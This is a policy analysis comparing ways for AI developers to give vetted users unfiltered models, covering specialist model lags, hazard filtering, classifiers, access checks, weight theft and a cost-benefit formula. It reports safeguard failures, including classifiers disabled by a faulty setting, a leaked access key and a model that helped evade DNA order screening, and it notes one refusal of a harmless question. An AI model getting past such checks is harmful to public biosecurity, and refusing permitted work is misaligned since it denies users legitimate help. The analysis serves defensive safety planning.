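Specialist models have also followed general ones quickly. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) appeared on 11 August, 33 days after the GPT-5.6 card. GPT-6 Cyber took longer, arriving 63 days after GPT-6 Astra and less than two weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra.

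GPT-5.6-Cyber differed from the public model mainly in refusing fewer requests. It completed 95 per cent of a set of requests from security researchers, while the standard GPT-5.6 with its safeguards completed 1.5 per cent. This gap is weak evidence of a difference in knowledge, because a model that refuses a task scores zero whether or not it could have done it. However, Help Net Security also reports that the cyber model beat the flagship on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

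OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newest model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) calls it a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, up from 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both models are security specialists, so most of that rise probably comes from the newer general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is built. A security team that stayed on the older model would have missed a relative gain of about 50 per cent in under three months.

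Another of OpenAI's results is harder to interpret because it compares two models that differ in both generation and specialisation. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, did so for 166 with the same software. To separate the effects of generation and specialisation, OpenAI would have to publish the number for GPT-6 Astra itself.

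Both lines are consistent with the idea that a specialist model can roughly keep pace with general ones if its developer retrains it from each new flagship. They also illustrate how the developer's priorities determine which users fall behind. OpenAI made a version of GPT-5.6 for security teams within five weeks but never made one for biologists.

### Restricted and government models elsewhere

Developers of most restricted models do not publish enough about training to show what kind of specialist each model is. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for US national security agencies in June 2025 and said the models refuse less often when working with classified material, but it did not describe how it trained them. Its newer Mythos models have no release lag because they share weights with the public Fable models.

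Government programmes sometimes use the same model as commercial ones. On 29 May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers and US government partners. The June system card describes this as a different route to approval, with its own checks on who is applying and why. Biodefence users get the same model as drug companies, with the same lags and the same weakness in virology, which matters more to them than to most other users.

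### BloombergGPT

The best-known model pretrained for a single profession comes from finance. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch. The team assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text, and trained the model on 569 billion tokens from the mixture. Training took 53 days on 512 Nvidia A100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.3 million, compared with $0.8 billion for the example run.

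The approach looked successful at first. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 per cent on a set of public financial tests, compared with 54.4 for BLOOM, an open general model with 176 billion parameters. Both scored about 39 per cent on MMLU, although BloombergGPT was trained with less than half as much compute. It therefore did much better in finance without any visible loss elsewhere. However, BLOOM was a fairly weak baseline because its developers had spent much of its training on languages other than English.

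OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before Bloomberg's paper appeared. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested it on several of the same tasks. GPT-4 correctly answered 76 per cent of questions in a test of calculations from financial reports, compared with 43 per cent for BloombergGPT. GPT-4 was also better at judging the sentiment of financial news. BloombergGPT was better at identifying the names of people, companies and places in financial documents, a narrow skill that depends on the conventions of the text and very little on reasoning.

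By the rule of six, BloombergGPT took about 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 120 times as much. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so BloombergGPT was about three years behind the frontier in compute when Bloomberg announced it. This is consistent with GPT-3, which took around 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020.

The two models also differed in post-training. Bloomberg reported results for its model after pretraining alone, while OpenAI had trained GPT-4 extensively to follow instructions. This difference must explain some of the gap in answering questions, though nobody has measured how much.

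### Early medical models

Medicine went through the same sequence a few months earlier. In December 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and the company MosaicML released BioMedLM, a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained entirely on biomedical papers and abstracts. It trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. It scored a record 50.3 per cent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

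The record stood for less than a month before *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reported 67.6 per cent for Flan-PaLM, a general Google model with 540 billion parameters and no special medical training. Training Flan-PaLM took about 500 times as much compute as training BioMedLM.

Google then trained a specialist from a general model, as OpenAI later did with GPT-Rosalind. Med-PaLM 2 was PaLM 2 with further training on medical questions, and Google offered it to selected customers. It scored 86.5 per cent on MedQA in May 2023. By November, Nori, Lee and colleagues had reached 90.2 per cent with GPT-4, without changing its weights, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* For each question, their software found similar solved questions and put them in the prompt. GPT-4 then reasoned through the problem several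 times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the software took the most common answer.

Google's specialist model lost to a competitor's flagship, GPT-4, rather than to its own base model, and nobody applied the same prompting to a medical version of GPT-4. The result therefore doesn't show that general models make specialist training unnecessary, though people often interpret it that way.

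### GPT-6 and protein design

Protein design was a more demanding test of general models, because the data are largely sequences and structures, for which scientists have built specialised models. In the June tests, neither GPT-5.5 nor Rosalind-5.5 could usefully judge which designed proteins would bind to a target. Given four attempts, the specialist Rosalind-5.5 succeeded in 3.1 per cent of cases and the flagship GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent, both far below OpenAI's proposed threshold for concern of 50 per cent.

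On 24 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general GPT-6 models could design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory experiments found evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) reported that about 11 per cent of the designs bound. OpenAI also tested new sequences for existing protein structures and redesigned the parts of an antibody that attach to a target.

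Models in the June test judged proteins that other software had designed, so their scores can't be compared directly with the November results. Still, less than a month after OpenAI released Rosalind-6, a general model family acquired a skill previously limited to specialised biology models.

However, general models have not displaced specialised ones here. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and select the candidates for the laboratory, so the 11 per cent success rate reflects both kinds of model working together. A similar arrangement could suit vetted users, with an up-to-date general model planning the work and a narrower model supplying what the general one lacks. This would be much cheaper than training a second flagship model if the narrow model can stay small, as most protein models are.

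### How much the old specialists reveal about a duplicate

In finance and medicine, separately pretrained specialist models have underperformed general ones. The difference in compute is a simpler explanation for most of these results than a rule that specialists always lose.

| Specialist | Training compute, FLOP | General model that overtook it | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedLM, 2022 | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Flan-PaLM | About 500 |
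| BloombergGPT, 2023 | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | GPT-4 | About 120 |
| Duplicate of a flagship | Same as the flagship | – | 1 |

BloombergGPT did not lose to BLOOM, a general model trained with similar compute, which suggests that specialising is not the problem. Gu, Tinn and colleagues made an older and cleaner comparison in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020). They trained PubMedBERT, a small model of the same design as Google's general BERT, from scratch on abstracts of medical papers. It averaged about 81 points across tasks such as finding the names of drugs and diseases, while BERT averaged about 76.

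The same study included BioBERT, whose developers continued BERT's pretraining on medical text. It averaged about 80. Continued pretraining therefore gave most of the benefit of starting from scratch, which agrees with the later experiments on branching. Part of PubMedBERT's remaining lead probably came from its vocabulary, which keeps whole many medical terms that BERT's splits into fragments. A duplicate and a late branch would both use the public model's vocabulary, so neither would have this advantage.

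The old specialists were also trained on a much smaller share of general text than a duplicate would be. Just over half of Bloomberg's corpus was financial, and all of BioMedLM's was biomedical. An unfiltered duplicate would differ from the public model in only a few per cent of its data, and results from the small twins suggest that its general ability would hardly suffer.

GPT-4 could overtake BloombergGPT in finance partly because OpenAI had trained it on a vast amount of public text, including a great deal about finance. Only about 0.7 per cent of BloombergGPT's training data was Bloomberg's own writing. A hazard-filtered public model would have little text on the withheld subject to learn from, so extra compute would close its gap with the duplicate on that subject more slowly.

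The comparison of seven medical models is also limited evidence about a late branch. Their general base models had probably already trained on much of the same medical literature, so training on it again had little to add. A filtered model would have more to learn from the withheld text.

In none of these cases did a specialist start with the same compute as the leading general model and then have to keep up with it. OpenAI's models come closest, but they depend on repeated training from new flagships. If a developer trained a duplicate once and never updated it, and frontier compute grew fivefold a year, the duplicate would be as far behind after about three years as BloombergGPT was at the start.

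## What a second run buys over one model with different safeguards

OpenAI retrains its specialist models from each new flagship, and vetted biologists wait weeks or months for the updated versions. A developer can avoid the retraining and the delay by serving everyone from one unfiltered model, with some of the refusals and classifiers switched off for vetted users.

### One model, several sets of safeguards

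*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes how this could work in cybersecurity. Classifiers block most users' requests for dual-use help, such as writing a working exploit for a software flaw. Security researchers can make the same requests once the developer has confirmed their identity, perhaps through a bug bounty programme, but the developer logs and monitors what they do more closely.

OpenAI already works partly this way. When it launched GPT-5.6, it said it could release the models to the public while reserving the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities for trusted defenders. In September, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full cyber capabilities. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos also share one set of weights.

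With one model and different safeguards, parity is automatic because both groups use the same weights. The extra training cost is close to zero, or at most the price of a short round of post-training to relax some refusals. Vetted users also don't need separate chips.

### What SecureBio found

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it let outside testers compare several versions of one checkpoint with different safeguards, as described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One version had its biological classifiers switched off but kept the model's own refusals. Another, which OpenAI calls "railfree" and has not released, had neither the classifiers nor the refusals. The rest had the full safeguards of the public product.

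The variants scored about the same on a test of practical virology, between about 59 and 62 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for human experts. SecureBio left refused questions out of these scores, so they measure the model's knowledge, not how much help a user would get.

The variants differed greatly in what they refused. In one test, SecureBio asked them to get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders for dangerous sequences.

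| Safeguards in place | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| The model's own refusals, early version | 2.1% |
| The model's own refusals, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models refused every such request even without classifiers. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused, though it sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping. Public users would not have noticed, because the classifiers blocked everything. But when a developer switches off classifiers for vetted users, the model's own refusals are the only barrier left. SecureBio makes the same point and adds that attackers might also get past the classifiers.

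SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI had repaired the fault and sent updated versions by 6 November. A developer who finds a hole in a hazard filter cannot respond that fast, because the model has already learned from the text that slipped through. This is one reason the Anthropic employee who doubted the value of filtering preferred classifiers, which the company can update whenever someone finds a new way around them.

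### The case for access controls

Wybitul argues that developers should control who receives an answer. In his system, the model refuses requests that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose, then tells the user which check would unlock the answer. Experts sort topics into risk categories. Moderate-risk topics require a commercial identity check that costs under $2, and high-risk topics require a credential such as a biosafety certificate.

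If developers apply these checks only to questions that their models already refuse, nobody is worse off, because a user can still accept the refusal instead of completing the check. Checks on questions that models now answer freely do burden users, but Wybitul thinks they are worthwhile for pathogen biology, where few queries are affected.

A separate specialist model needs the identity checks too, so they don't favour either plan. At $2 each, checking 200,000 people would cost $400,000, or 0.05% of the $0.8 billion cost of the duplicate run.

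Wybitul also points out that the classifiers have to work fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they screen, and an attacker can exploit the difference. He accepts that separate models avoid this problem.

### What a filter adds when safeguards fail

Rathi and Radford note that attackers have found cheap ways past even the classifiers of closed models. They therefore propose a filtered model for the public and a branch made late in training for trusted users. This avoids the cost of two separate runs, which Anthropic calls prohibitive.

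Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is imprecise for dual-use subjects, where a developer wants to control what the model does for a particular user. They still think filtering is safer while the alternatives are so easy to defeat.

Safeguards can also fail with no attacker involved. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. On the platforms where contractors rate and test models, a setting meant for internal use had switched off the biological classifiers and the logs that would have revealed the problem. For eleven months, around 50,000 people had access without those classifiers, and many of the vendors that hired them did little screening.

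Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts. It marked 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from the company's own staff or from people paid to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the contractors had been using a filtered model, the fault would have mattered much less, because the missing classifiers would have had less to block.

A second incident on the same platforms is less encouraging for the two-model plan. A few contractors obtained an access key they should not have had, and for about two weeks it also let them use Mythos Preview with no blocking classifiers. Mythos Preview was restricted, as a specialist model would be. Putting hazardous knowledge in a separate model protects it only if the developer also keeps that model off platforms that thousands of outsiders use.

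### Stolen and published weights

The value of a filter depends heavily on whether the developer publishes the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company with closed weights can monitor requests and answers, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can modify it as they like. A company that publishes its weights cannot use the one-model plan, because users can run the model without the company's classifiers and train the refusals away. It could still publish a filtered model and keep the specialist one private.

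O'Brien and colleagues see filtering as an additional safeguard for closed models, because classifiers stop most attacks but are unlikely to stop all. A model that resists tampering also gives the developer better evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. The developer can argue that the model is unable to help with a weapon, which is a stronger claim than saying it will refuse.

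A stolen closed model is in effect an open one, because the thief has its weights. If the model was filtered, the thief has to train the hazardous knowledge back in, whereas a single unfiltered model would already have it. Relearning experiments have shown that this retraining takes little computing, but O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to obtain. The harmless stand-in dataset they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make. A real weapons dataset would probably require scarcer expertise.

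A thief would prefer the unfiltered weights, which exist under either plan. The benefit of a second run is only how much less likely someone is to steal those weights when they serve a few thousand vetted users instead of the whole public. A specialist model that runs on 128 chips should be easier to guard than a model copied across several data centres, but an intruder with access to the developer's central storage could take either.

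In May 2025, Anthropic listed theft of its weights and abuse of exemptions for trusted users among the ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model. It judged both unlikely. A second run somewhat reduces the risk from theft but leaves the risk from abused exemptions almost unchanged, because vetted users have access to the hazardous knowledge under both plans.

### A filtered model that can search the web

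A filtered model can still use dangerous information it looks up, as O'Brien and colleagues showed when they put abstracts in the prompt. The Anthropic employee expected this problem to grow as models do more of their own research. Anthropic had also tried filtering what its models retrieve, but did not find that reassuring enough.

Critics of filtering argue that a developer needs working refusals or classifiers to stop a model that can search from helping an attacker, and that a developer who has them doesn't need the filter.

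O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little because a person could run the same search without it, but this underestimates what current models do with search results. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on bede.im, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick gave several models a harmless laboratory question on which scientists have published little. Four open-weight models searched the literature and wrote reports in 3 to 27 minutes. Quick, an expert in the method, graded the reports at 60 to 85 per cent. Besides finding papers, writing such a report involves comparing conflicting ones, which takes expertise that most people lack.

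Rathi and Radford reply more convincingly that a model without the hazardous knowledge has to work through the problem at length in its written reasoning, which gives classifiers much more text to examine. An attacker may be able to disguise one question but would find it harder to disguise pages of reasoning about a virus. Filtering the training data would then make the classifiers more effective and also limit the damage when they fail.

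The critics also assume that safeguards either work or don't. Suppose safeguards let through 1 determined attacker in 100, and the filtered model's missing knowledge stops half of those who get through. Then 1 in 200 succeeds. The one-half figure is a guess, and whether the improvement is worth training a second model depends on the actual numbers.

### What other developers' models change

An attacker who finds one company's model unhelpful can try another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question from Constantinides and Quick on biosecurity grounds, while DeepSeek's model answered it for about four cents. This was one harmless question, so it does not show that open models would help with a weapon. But a filter on Claude can prevent only the harm that people could not do with DeepSeek or Kimi. Kimi K3 is about four and a half months behind the best public model, so for any given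 level of ability, the filter may make a difference for less than a year.

Filtering might spare ordinary scientists some refusals. A developer that trusted its filter could relax the classifiers that block harmless biology questions on the public model. But it would probably keep them if it worried that the model could find the filtered material through web search. A broad filter might also remove too much knowledge for the model to answer those questions well.

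### When a second run pays for itself

A second run is worth its cost when the expected harm it averts exceeds what the developer spends on training, serving and delay:

$$P \times f \times H > T + S + D$$

*P* is the probability that, while the single unfiltered model is in service, someone defeats its safeguards or steals its weights and causes a disaster with its help. *f* is the fraction of that risk that filtering the public model would remove, and *H* is the damage from the disaster in dollars. *T* is the cost of training the second model, *S* is the cost of serving it, and *D* is the cost of any delay to other models or to sales.

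The fraction *f* excludes disasters that would have happened anyway because the attacker had vetted access, stole the specialist weights, searched the web or used another company's model.

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and *f* is 10 per cent. The table gives the smallest *P* at which each kind of second model pays for itself. It uses the $0.8 billion example run, assumes post-training is half the cost of a run, and adds $2.2 million for a year of serving from two copies. Only the last row includes a value for *D*, which is based on the revenue the chips would otherwise have earned.

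| Second model | Cost | Smallest *P* at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Late branch, post-training transferred at a tenth of the cost | $58 million | 0.06% |
| Late branch, post-training repeated in full | $418 million | 0.4% |
| Duplicate run | $802 million | 0.8% |
| Duplicate run on chips taken from paying customers | $1.4 billion | 1.4% |

Adding a year of post-training upgrades, at the $0.4 billion assumed earlier, would raise the duplicate's threshold from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. If *f* were 1 per cent instead of 10, every threshold would be ten times as high, and the duplicate without upgrades would be worth its cost only if the single model had at least an 8 per cent chance of contributing to a disaster. The cheapest late branch would still be worth its cost at a 0.6 per cent chance.

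A duplicate run and a late branch give the public the same filtered model, so they prevent about the same amount of harm. The duplicate costs $744 million more than the cheapest late branch but adds no safety. A developer could justify the extra cost only if the duplicate served vetted users much better, and the small-scale experiments give little reason to expect that.

Nobody has measured *P*. SecureBio's tests measure how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests, not how likely a determined attacker is to succeed eventually. Anthropic's search of 133 million unscreened exchanges is somewhat reassuring, but the people in them were mostly doing paid work in short conversations.

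Nobody has measured *f* either. In Anthropic's filtering experiment, the model's margin over guessing on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell by a third. The corresponding drop in successful attacks could be much larger or smaller, and the experiment did not involve web search. To estimate *f*, a developer could give testers a filtered and an unfiltered model, both with search tools and classifiers, and compare how far they get on a safe stand-in for a dangerous task.

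The cost of delay is also unknown, because no developer has published what delaying a flagship model by a few weeks costs. Training and serving costs are uncertain by a factor of a few, but estimates of *P* and *f* could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The developer pays all the costs on the right side of the formula, but most of the harm on the left side would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses would set *H* far below $1 trillion and might reject a second model that a government would want it to train.

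### The four routes compared

If GRAM, the method with removable modules, worked at frontier scale, the developer would pay for only one main run. GRAM also handles several subjects at once. Anthropic reports that a model with four modules can take 16 configurations, each of which would otherwise need its own filtered run.

The table compares GRAM with the other routes, using the $0.8 billion example run. The late branch's range depends on how much post-training the developer has to repeat.

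| Route | Extra compute | Parity outside the withheld subject | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate run | About $800 million | Close at launch in small twins, then lost unless the developer repeats each upgrade | Theft of the specialist weights, abuse of vetted access, public models that search the web |
| Late branch | About $56 million to $416 million | Close at launch, with upgrades easier to transfer | The same as for a duplicate run |
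| One run with removable modules | Little beyond the main run | Close in models of up to 5 billion parameters, untested in production | Theft of the complete weights, abuse of vetted access, public models that search the web |
| One model with different safeguards | Almost none | Automatic | All the knowledge sits behind the public product, so any failure of the safeguards or theft of the weights exposes it |
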